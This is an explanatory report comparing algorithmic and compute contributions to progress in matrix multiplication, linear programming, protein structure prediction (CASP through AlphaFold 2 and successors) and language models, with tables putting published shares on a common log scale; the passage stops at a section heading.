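Worst-case formulas leave out constant factors, so a method that takes 5n² steps and one that takes 5,000n² steps both count as n². To check whether this had distorted their results, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the algorithm families. The gains were almost the same with the constants included, but Sherry and Thompson warn that the check may have missed the most complicated algorithms, and they give matrix multiplication as an important exception.

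A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way of multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. But as far as Sherry and Thompson could find, nobody had implemented the methods that followed a 1990 breakthrough, because the constant factors in their running times were too large.

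In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication can be as low as 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. The first proof did not give an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied one, which it calls "galactic" because the constants are still enormous.

A large constant factor can cancel the gain from a smaller exponent, as an invented example shows. Suppose that for a matrix with n rows, the ordinary method takes n³ steps and a new method takes 10¹² × n^2.25. With 10,000 rows, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹, so the new method would be 1,000 times faster if only the exponents mattered. With the constant included, it is faster only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. Such a matrix would have 10³² entries, far more than any computer can store.

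Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, likewise concludes that the result would not change practical computing. The result also does not rule out faster practical methods. The proof gives a minimum of n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices. For 10,000 rows that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the ordinary method.

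Practical progress can also come before theoretical progress, as in linear programming. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the field's two big open problems. One was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm is at most a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the input numbers have. For earlier efficient methods, the limit on the number of steps grew with the number of digits.

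A worst-case limit does not show that the new algorithm is faster on the problems companies solve. Better algorithms had already made existing solvers 3,300 times faster by 2004, when nobody knew whether a strongly polynomial method existed. To compete with them, the new algorithm would have to take fewer steps on ordinary problems, with little computation per step.

The other solution, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, concerns the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the conjecture was about how far apart two corners can be. OpenAI's model proved that on some shapes, the number of steps in even the shortest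 route grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. So no version of the simplex method can be efficient in every case, but it is still as fast as before on the problems where it already worked well.

SAT has also had a theoretical breakthrough, the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, covered in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time to solve the hardest SAT problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A better limit for the hardest problems won't necessarily help with practical ones. CDCL solvers are fast on those because practical problems usually have patterns that let the solver rule out large parts of the search.

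AI has also improved the known bounds for some of the most familiar problems in computing. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists methods that beat the long-standing n log n bound for multiplying whole numbers and for computing Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies. If Sherry and Thompson repeated their survey today, they would probably find that the slowdown since the 1970s had ended. They would count each new bound as progress from its publication date, even if no one could run the algorithm on a problem big enough to benefit.

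## What drove protein structure prediction from the first CASP rounds to AlphaFold?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are part of the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Researchers have therefore spent more than 50 years trying to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. They can't try every shape, because a moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

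Unlike a SAT solver, a program that predicts a protein's shape cannot check its own answer, so somebody has to measure the real protein. The field therefore depends on a blind contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Research groups receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to reply, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

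### How CASP scores a prediction

The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions when the predicted and measured structures are laid on top of each other. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction places 40% of residues within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores 70.

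Some CASP targets are much easier than others. If a target is related to a protein whose structure is already public, a program can use that structure as a template. A free-modelling target has no detectable relative among the known structures, so the program must predict its shape without a template. Even the targets with templates tend to be hard. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen, recently measured structure would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

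Scores from different years are only roughly comparable because the proteins change each time. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* points out that the units being scored also change. Assessors often split a large protein into parts and score each part separately, but they keep two parts together if some group has predicted how they fit. As programs improve, the units become larger and harder to predict, which can hide some of the progress.

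### From simulating physics to copying and assembling

The most direct approach is to simulate the forces between atoms and follow the chain as it folds. Jumper and colleagues say this has failed for even moderate-sized proteins mainly because the simulations need too much compute and the models of the physics are not accurate enough. Faster computers help with the first problem but do not make the models more accurate.

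Copying from templates worked much better and needed little compute. It depended more on a good search for related proteins than on a large computer. A server called HHpred was among the most accurate at template-based targets in the 2010 and 2012 contests, yet *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* reports that it was about 350 times as fast as the other leading groups.

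Templates also became easier to find. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, grew from about 3,000 entries in 1994 to more than 170,000 in 2020. Free-modelling targets made up 26 of HHpred's 147 targets in 2010 and 15 of 126 in 2012. The archive's growth thus turned some hard problems into easy ones, a contribution that scores on hard targets alone don't measure.

For proteins without a template, the most successful method for many years was to assemble the shape from fragments. Rosetta, developed in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, takes short pieces of known structures, typically three or nine residues long, whose sequences resemble parts of the new protein. It swaps pieces in and out at random, keeps changes that improve an approximate energy score, and repeats the process to produce thousands of candidate shapes. Like a chess program,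 Rosetta searches at run time, and it can use as much compute as is available. From 2005, volunteers ran Rosetta on their home computers through Rosetta@home, which grew to use tens of thousands of machines.

### Contacts from correlated mutations

The next source of information was evolution. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other. A biologist who lines up the same protein from thousands of species will find that the two positions tend to change together, and can infer that they touch.

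Early attempts to infer contacts between residues from correlated mutations gave many false positives. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also change together, even if they are far apart. Around 2011, researchers adopted statistical methods that separate direct from indirect correlations. These methods needed many related sequences, which cheap gene sequencing was beginning to supply.

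The improvement reached CASP a few years later. According to the organisers, 27% of the best method's predicted contacts were correct in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The Prediction Center's *Discussion* of the free-modelling category says that by 2016, contact predictions were becoming useful in practice for proteins without templates.

DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. Its neural network predicted how far apart pairs of residues are, which gives more information than predicting whether they touch. A second step adjusted the chain until its distances matched the predictions as closely as possible. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 structures, and AlphaFold produced highly accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 free-modelling domains (domains are the parts of a protein that fold separately).

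AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a completely new design. It works as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up.
2. A network with 48 blocks updates two tables, one describing the aligned sequences and the other describing every pair of residues. Information passes between the tables in every block.
3. Within the second table, the network compares residues in groups of three. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the three distances have to fit together.
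4. A final module treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, and moves and turns the pieces into place.
5. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process.

Unlike the first AlphaFold, AlphaFold 2 learns to predict the positions of atoms directly. In 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group.

### The stagnant years and the two jumps

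When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, it published a chart of the winning team's median score on free-modelling targets. Most of these values are approximate:

| Contest | Year | Best team's median GDT_TS on hard targets | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP11 | 2006–2014 | Between 30 and 40, with no clear trend | Refinements of fragment assembly |
| CASP12 | 2016 | 40 | Contacts from correlated mutations |
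| CASP13 | 2018 | 59 | Networks that predict contacts and distances |
| CASP14 | 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

The chart does not cover the first six contests, but *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016. Most of it was on moderately difficult proteins, while the hardest ones remained intractable.

Another measure is the average score of the best prediction from any group for each free-modelling target. By the organisers' figures, it rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. This rise is smaller than the one in the chart, partly because different groups used to do best on different proteins, so the best predictions from all groups together scored higher than those of any one group.

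Computers became far faster during the decade when progress stalled, and Rosetta had the use of volunteers' computers throughout. With the methods of the time, therefore, faster computers alone did little to improve predictions for hard proteins, though they may have been necessary for the methods that came next.

### The compute behind AlphaFold 2

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four days. At their advertised top speed, the chips could have performed at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, and the true figure is lower because no program keeps a chip fully busy. The image classifier ViT-H/14, also from 2020, took about half that maximum. GPT-3, from the same year, took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, at least 40 times as much as AlphaFold 2.

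The total compute was several times higher. DeepMind trained five versions and, for each protein, kept the prediction that the system scored as most reliable. It also had to train an earlier network to produce some of the training data. In the paper, DeepMind does not report the compute it used on designs it tried and dropped.

Once trained, AlphaFold 2 takes little compute to run. Jumper and colleagues report that a protein of 384 residues takes about 1.1 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the database search. Rosetta searched for each protein's shape from scratch, whereas AlphaFold 2 does most of its computation once, during training. Stockfish's neural network similarly shifted compute from play to training.

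### Does compute explain 87% of the progress?

Thompson and colleagues studied protein structure prediction alongside chess and Go. They found that compute explained 87% of the variance in GDT_TS on free-modelling targets, and that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6.7-point gain.

The regression has five data points. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the contests of 2006 to 2018 and found figures for the predictors' compute in almost none of them. One point is the first AlphaFold, whose compute they guessed by multiplying the figure for another program, ProSPr, by four. They warn that this guess may leave out a very large training run and the use of several networks together.

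With so few data points, the 87% is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for R² of roughly 8% to 99%. The interval for the gain from a tenfold increase is narrower but still wide, at about 2 to 11 points. Neither interval accounts for errors in the compute estimates.

An analysis of only the changes from one system to the next gives a gain of 7.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.95. In chess, the relationship almost disappeared under the same analysis. The protein result is based on only four changes, and it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of methods if the systems that used far more compute also had new designs, as both AlphaFolds did.

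The paper's appendix contains a better test, because it holds the method fixed. The Rosetta@home group ran its program with more and more compute by generating more candidates for each protein. These are the fitted results, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Targets | Starting score | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (no template) | 32 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 66 | 0.8 |
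| Easy (good template) | 77 | 0.6 |

Thompson and colleagues report these gains as 3–8% and call them strong support for the role of compute. But the coefficients in their results are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, so the percentages appear to be ten times too large. Compute explains 77–97% of the variance in this experiment, but it was the only factor that changed.

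On hard targets, a tenfold increase in compute with a fixed method adds about 0.3 points, roughly a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the main regression. The regression's figure is probably higher because it includes the effect of better methods. Compute grew about 100,000-fold across the five systems. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase, that growth would have raised Rosetta's score from 32 to about 34.

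This experiment is also limited because it tested only run-time compute, for one program that was probably already past the point where more candidates helped much. A neural network might gain a lot more from extra training compute. Still, the result suggests that the step from Rosetta to AlphaFold 2 has no meaningful compute-equivalent gain, because no realistic amount of compute would bring Rosetta to a score near 90.

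### What happens when parts of AlphaFold 2 are missing

Jumper and colleagues removed or changed parts of their system to see how much accuracy it lost. They concluded that many different mechanisms contribute. Several of their results bear on the split between methods, data and compute:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use only one of the two ways of comparing residues in threes | Still high, but lower than with both |
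| Skip the final clean-up with a physical model | No loss |
| Run the main network once instead of averaging several runs, which makes it 8 times as fast | Little or no loss |
| Train only on measured structures, not on the system's own predictions | Still high, but considerably lower |
| Leave out BFD, a database of 2.2 billion sequences | 0.4 points lower |
| Leave out MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples | 0.7 points lower |
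| Leave out both databases | 6.1 points lower |

The two databases overlap, so either can largely replace the other. When both were removed, accuracy fell very little for most proteins but by more than 20 points for a few. This is because accuracy falls sharply when AlphaFold 2 finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves only slightly beyond about 100.

Training AlphaFold on its own predictions makes it hard to separate the contribution of data from that of compute. DeepMind used a trained network to predict the unmeasured structures of about 356,000 protein sequences. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. The predicted examples therefore combined real sequences with structures produced by the method and the compute.

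Ahdritz and colleagues tested how many measured structures such a network needs. They built OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, and retrained it on random subsets of the Protein Data Bank in fairly short runs. They scored it with lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares predicted and measured distances between nearby residues. OpenFold reached 0.83 with the full training set and passed 0.81 with 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the set. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018, although the two were scored on different proteins.

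The first AlphaFold was trained on about 29 times as many structures as that smallest subset contained. This is strong evidence that the new design makes much better use of each structure. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, much of the improvement was data-augmenting, a kind of progress they found little of in image classification.

However, OpenFold's result does not show that 1,000 structures would have been enough in 1994, because the retrained networks still had the modern sequence databases. Swiss-Prot, the main curated collection of protein sequences, had only about 40,000 entries in 1994, so many proteins would have fallen below the threshold of 30 relatives. The network's designers could also test their ideas on the full archive.

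### Replacing the alignment, and simplifying the network

Later systems reached high accuracy with other combinations of method, data and compute. ESMFold, which researchers at Meta released in 2022, does not align related sequences. Instead, it uses a language model that learned some of the evolutionary patterns such alignments reveal by training to fill in missing amino acids in tens of millions of sequences. Accuracy rose as the researchers enlarged the language model, up to 15 billion parameters. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, and its accuracy was lower still on proteins with few known relatives.

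ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, has narrowed or closed the gap. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 builds on a language model trained on billions of proteins. Its makers at the research institute Biohub found it more accurate than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 version, and have used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. The biologist Martin Steinegger, whose team found the first ESMFold poor at unusual proteins, still wants to know how well ESMFold2 handles them.

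Part of the special structure of AlphaFold 2's network also proved replaceable. AlphaFold 3 used a simplified module, as *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases* describes. In 2025, researchers at Apple went further with SimpleFold, which uses ordinary transformer blocks and does not compare residues in threes. With 3 billion parameters, it came close to the best systems on standard tests.

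But SimpleFold learned from about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier systems. Jumper and colleagues had few measured structures for training AlphaFold 2, so they had to build geometry into the network, which they say made it learn far more efficiently from those structures. Its successors could learn the geometry from AlphaFold 2's predictions. Comparing only SimpleFold's design and compute with those of older systems would miss how much SimpleFold owes to AlphaFold 2.

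General-purpose AI models still depend heavily on stored data to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write their own prediction code. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

### Results since 2020

CASP can no longer measure much progress on single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the median of the best scores passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024. They think most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as measurement error allows. The flat scores since 2022 are therefore weak evidence about how fast either algorithms or compute improved.

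The remaining gains came mostly from avoiding bad failures. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best prediction had the right overall fold for every target in the 2024 contest. Groups did better if they used AlphaFold 3 or built their own sets of related sequences. Language models gave no clear advantage, and no group relied on them alone.

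Protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound to each other, are harder to predict and offer a better test of what run-time compute can do. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes with high accuracy. These teams clearly beat AlphaFold's default results, partly by generating huge numbers of candidates and choosing among them. But extra candidates are of little use unless a program can identify the best one. When the organisers gave every team about 8,000 ready-made candidates per target, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the predictions generally did not get closer to the measured structures, though some weaker teams improved.

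RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds, is the clearest example of structure prediction with less data. In 2024, deep learning was no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, and both did very badly without a template, even though the groups had modern networks and computers. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably that the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

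The latest contest, CASP17, ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects the best result. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores. It is also unclear how much the supercomputer contributed to the win, because the team had better inputs and a method for choosing among predictions.

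### Methods, data and compute in the jump of 2020

The jump from 59 to 87 between 2018 and 2020 is the easiest part of this history to break down, because the laboratory data hardly changed and so can explain very little of it. AlphaFold 2 learned only from structures released by 30 April 2018, just before the 2018 contest began. The sequences in BFD, one of its sources, came mostly from collections made in 2017. Some of its other sources were newer, including MGnify, but leaving out MGnify lowered the score by less than a point.

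That leaves methods and compute, and the evidence favours methods. OpenFold matched the first AlphaFold after a short training run on a small fraction of the structures. Rival groups also improved quickly after seeing DeepMind's approach, and the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018. These results don't show what percentage of the progress came from methods. Training the 2018 network with the compute of 2020 would test this directly, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

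Over the whole period since 1994, data matter much more. Correlated mutations are useless without large collections of sequences, and the networks needed thousands of measured structures to learn from. But better methods made this information useful for hard proteins, so the gain from having both can't be credited to either alone. Calculating Shapley values would require results for old methods with new data and for new methods with old data. OpenFold provides a few results for new methods with old structure data, but none with old sequence data.

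Compute is the hardest factor to assess. It was necessary, since AlphaFold 2 could not have run on the computers of 1994, but its estimated contribution depends on which method is held fixed as the hardware improves. Better hardware would account for a large gain with AlphaFold 2's design, but would add only a point or two to Rosetta's score. Choosing a figure between these extremes would require the compute budgets of the systems in between, which most CASP entrants never published.

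## Do the published shares measure the same thing?

Published estimates of the algorithmic share range from about 5% for some pairs of language models to about 70% for some pairs of image classifiers. Part of that spread arises because the studies use different statistical methods, score performance on different scales, count different things as compute, and compare systems at different levels of performance. Any of these choices can change the share by tens of percentage points.

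### Regressions without a time term

Compute and methods both improve from year to year. If an analyst relates performance to compute alone, the regression credits compute with much of what better methods did. Take five invented game-playing programs in a field where ten times as much compute always adds 100 points, and five years of better methods always add another 100:

| Program | Year | Compute | Score |
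|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 2005 | 10 | 1,200 |
| C | 2010 | 100 | 1,400 |
| D | 2015 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| E | 2015 | 10 | 1,400 |

The score rises by 600 points from A to D, 300 from compute and 300 from methods, so the algorithmic share is 50%. But a line fitted to the scores against the logarithm of compute has a slope of 185 points per tenfold increase in compute, nearly twice the true value, and an R² of 0.85. Someone who reads R² as compute's share would attribute only 15% of the progress to algorithms.

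Adding the year to the regression recovers both true values, but only because of program E, which combines modern methods with little compute. Without E, compute always grows tenfold every five years, and the data would be equally consistent with methods contributing nothing and compute contributing 200 points per tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues, whose formula for language models does include time, list this problem among their study's limitations. Developers introduced new methods and larger scale together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

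Thompson and colleagues included no time term in their main regressions for chess, Go, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. They controlled for a time trend only in oil exploration, where they had to because the success rate of BP's drilling at a given level of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out.

The paper's appendix test uses changes from one observation to the next. This largely removes a steady trend, because methods that improve at a constant pace add about the same amount to every change. The link with compute then weakens in weather and oil as well as in chess. Compute explains 94% of the variance in the error of three-day temperature forecasts, but only 37% of the variance in changes in that error. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, no statistically significant relationship remains. For BP's wells, the share of variance explained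 falls from 85% to 18%.

The chess result, where R² falls from 0.88 to 0.03, is harder to interpret. It uses 82 changes, but the main regression has only 31 programs, so the two analyses must use different data. Overall, the appendix supports the claim that compute improves performance in most of these fields, but it provides little evidence for the size of the published shares.

Thompson and colleagues also define compute's contribution more broadly than most. They write in their conclusion that it implicitly includes the changes to algorithms needed to use more computing power. In a swap experiment, those changes would count as software.

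A time term does not remove the bias from differences between developers in the same year. Whitfill expects this bias because a company probably learns how good its methods are, for instance from smaller experiments, before deciding how much compute to use.

### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Elo, loss, accuracy, GDT_TS and the number of problems solved all respond differently to extra compute, so the same two multipliers can produce different shares. The effect is easiest to see with a score that has a ceiling. Suppose better methods make a system 100 times as efficient while its compute grows 10,000-fold, which gives algorithms a log share of one third. Two tests measure the progress, and on both of them the percentage of correct answers follows an S-shaped curve:

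score = 100 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The old system starts at x = 0 on the easy test and at x = −6 on the hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods, old compute | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| New methods, old compute | 88.1 | 1.8 |
| Old methods, new compute | 98.2 | 11.9 |
| New methods, new compute | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| Algorithmic share if the methods come first | 77% | 3% |
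| Algorithmic share if the compute comes first | 3% | 77% |
| Shapley value | 40% | 40% |

On the easy test, the first upgrade produces most of the gain because it leaves little room for the second to improve the score. On the hard test, the first upgrade raises the score only slightly, and the second produces most of the gain. A researcher who ran the new methods on the old computer would therefore attribute 77% of the gain to algorithms on the easy test and 3% on the hard one, even though the technical progress is the same. Averaging over both orders gives algorithms 40% on either test, still above the log share of 33%. If the researcher measured x instead of the percentage score, every method would give 33%.

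Rescaling also changes results in real data. Thompson and colleagues reran their regressions with the logarithm of Elo in place of Elo. The R² rose from 0.49 to 0.63 for Go and fell from 0.88 to 0.80 for chess, so more than half of the apparent difference between the two games disappeared.

The scale matters less when researchers average over the orders and scores are not near their minimum or maximum. Erdil and Besiroglu recalculated their Shapley values for image classification in log-odds, which correspond to x in the formula above, and none of the algorithmic shares changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

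Saturation is a bigger problem for newer language models. Ho and colleagues combine benchmarks by assuming the same kind of S-shaped curve for each one and estimating the underlying capability. The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every model still scores near the bottom of the scale.

### Faster machines and bigger budgets

In classical problems, growth in compute usually means faster machines. In deep learning, it means growth in total training compute, which also increases when developers buy more chips or run them for longer.

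Gundlach and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models with growth of seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for 38% of the combined gain. The researchers also point out that Moore's law would have produced only a 32-fold gain in ten years. Measured against that, the algorithmic share rises to 74%, because the comparison leaves out the growth in spending on AI.

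The hardware figures for classical problems are inconsistent too. Mazumder and Radchenko took their 570,000-fold hardware gain, or 83% a year from 1993 to 2015, from the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Koch and colleagues instead ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on both old and new computers and found, as Ho and colleagues report, that hardware had become about 20 times as fast, or 17% faster each year. The periods differ, but much of the gap is probably because the first figure is for supercomputers and the second is for ordinary machines.

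### The target and the baseline

Compute-equivalent gains also depend on how well the systems must perform and which older method they replace. The effect can be large. At about 10²² FLOP, Ho and colleagues' statistical analysis of published models puts the transformer's compute savings at 6.6× (95% interval 3.2× to 28.2×), while Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves put them at 352×. Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage over the LSTM grow with scale. Hernandez and Brown got 61× by comparing the transformer with an older network for translating English into French.

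In image classification, the accuracy target matters most near the top of the scale. From AlexNet in 2012 to ViT-H/14 in 2020, training compute doubled about every 7.4 months. Combining that pace with Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times for different targets gives these log shares:

| Target accuracy (top-1) | Time for the compute needed to halve | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 49% |
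| 80% | 6.7 months | 52% |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 58% |
| 88% | 0.67 months | 92% |

If the old method could never reach the target, the gain would be infinite and the share 100%. Solvers come close to this case. Koch and colleagues found that for 62% of the problems in one recent benchmark, the time needed fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds in twenty years. Better hardware and software together made solvers at least 830 times as fast on those problems, and possibly far more.

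The choice of baseline can even determine whether algorithms appear to have contributed at all. Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly gain from algorithms of 63% relative to an LSTM and zero relative to a modern transformer. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for 26% of progress under the first baseline and none under the second.

The algorithmic share also depends on which models count as the frontier. The combined-benchmark study found that the compute needed for a given capability fell 6-fold a year for the most capable models and 9-fold a year for the models with the best methods, whatever their size. At the same growth in compute, the algorithmic share would be 56% for the first group and 61% for the second.

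For language models, then, the choice of compute measure and the choice of scale together produce a wide range of log shares:

| Gain from algorithms over about a decade | Growth in compute | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3,360× (reconstruction at 2023 levels of compute) | 10,000,000× (largest training runs) | 34% |
| 22,000× (statistical estimate) | 10,000,000× (largest training runs) | 38% |
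| 20× (reconstruction for small models) | 32× (Moore's law) | 46% |
| 22,000× (statistical estimate) | 32× (Moore's law) | 74% |

The third row is the most relevant to someone who trained small models on a fixed budget throughout. The last row is the least realistic, because it combines an efficiency gain estimated for large models with the hardware growth available to a small developer. People often make this kind of comparison, though, when they say algorithmic progress is faster than Moore's law.

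### The shares on one scale

The log share makes the figures easier to compare because it doesn't depend on an R² or on the order of upgrades. It still depends on how each study defines compute and on which target and baseline the study uses.

A post on the blog Overcoming Bias gives separate hardware and algorithm speedups for several classical problems. In one example, from a report by White House advisers, a production-planning task solved by linear programming ran 43 million times as fast after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. The post also quotes figures for large systems of equations with few non-zero terms and for N-body simulations, which track many objects that attract one another.

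| Problem | Period | Gain from algorithms | Growth in compute | What counts as compute | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 10,000,000× | Training compute | 38% |
| Linear programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | Speed of one machine | 42% |
| Image classification | 2012–2020 | 1,700× | 8,500× | Training compute | 45% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2015 | 780,000× | 570,000× | Supercomputers | 51% |
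| Mixed-integer programming (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | Speed of one machine | 57% |
| N-body simulation | 30 years | 10¹⁰× | 10⁷× | Hardware | 59% |
| Sparse systems of equations | 25 years | 10⁶× | 10⁴× | Hardware | 60% |
| Linear programming (production planning) | 15 years | 43,000× | 1,000× | Processor speed | 61% |
| Chess (Stockfish 3 to 13) | 2013–2021 | 32× | 8× | Speed of a desktop processor | 63% |
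| Protein structure prediction | – | – | – | – | – |

The image-classification row combines Erdil and Besiroglu's average doubling time of 8.95 months with the growth in compute from AlexNet to ViT-H/14. Their fitted equation gives algorithms a lower share, 35%, over a wider range of models. In that equation, effective compute rises by about 4.5 units between the smallest and largest networks in their data, and ten years of better methods would account for 1.6 of those units.

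SAT solving has no row in the table because the swap experiment counted solved problems and did not measure how much faster the solvers became. The regressions for chess and Go cannot be converted either, because an R² does not measure gains in efficiency.

Protein structure prediction has no reliable figure for either the growth in compute or the gain from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues had compute figures for only five systems, and one of those was a guess. The gain from algorithms is even harder to estimate. Rosetta gained 0.3 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so it would need about 10¹⁸³ times as much compute to go from a score of 32 to AlphaFold 2's 87. Compute grew about 100,000-fold across the five systems, which would give algorithms a log share of 97%. Thompson and colleagues' regression leaves 13% for everything except compute, and any figure between the two would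 be arbitrary.

### Which differences remain

The published figures disagree much less when put on the common scale. The shares now run from 38% to 63%, so neither algorithms nor compute is negligible in any row. The *Overcoming Bias* post similarly described algorithms as typically improving at a rate well within a factor of two of hardware's. Every completed row of the table fits that description, and of the earlier figures, only the one for spin systems, at 70%, falls outside it.

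The shares also no longer separate deep learning sharply from classical computing. Image classification, at 45%, falls between Koch and colleagues' two estimates for linear and mixed-integer programming. Estimates for linear programming alone range from 42% to 61% depending on the period and the problems, which is nearly as wide as the range across the whole table.

Language models still have the lowest share, well below chess and the production-planning task, but that ranking is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives a share of 30% to 57% if compute doubles every six months. The equivalent range for image classification is 22% to 67%. Measuring compute by Moore's law would move language models from the bottom of the table to the top. The 63% for chess is also uncertain, because it leaves out the compute used to train Stockfish's neural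 network.

The yearly gains from algorithms differ more clearly than the shares do. Algorithms multiplied efficiency by about 2.7 a year for language models, 2.5 for image classifiers, 2.0 for production planning, 1.8 for mixed-integer programming up to 2015 and 1.5 for Stockfish. Koch and colleagues' figures work out at 1.2 a year for mixed-integer programming and 1.1 for linear programming. Language models have the lowest algorithmic share in the table despite the fastest estimated algorithmic progress, because their training compute grew even faster.

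## Are algorithmic shares high only where compute was scarce?

On the common scale of log shares, algorithms contributed most to Stockfish, which runs on ordinary desktop processors, and least to language models, which train on some of the world's largest computers. One possible explanation is that people who can't get more compute put more work into improving algorithms.

Slow growth in compute could also explain the difference, because it raises the algorithmic share even if algorithms improve no faster than in other areas. Abundant compute may also help researchers discover better algorithms, because it lets them run more experiments and gives them more reason to develop methods that work well on large computers.

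### The same algorithmic progress can give different shares

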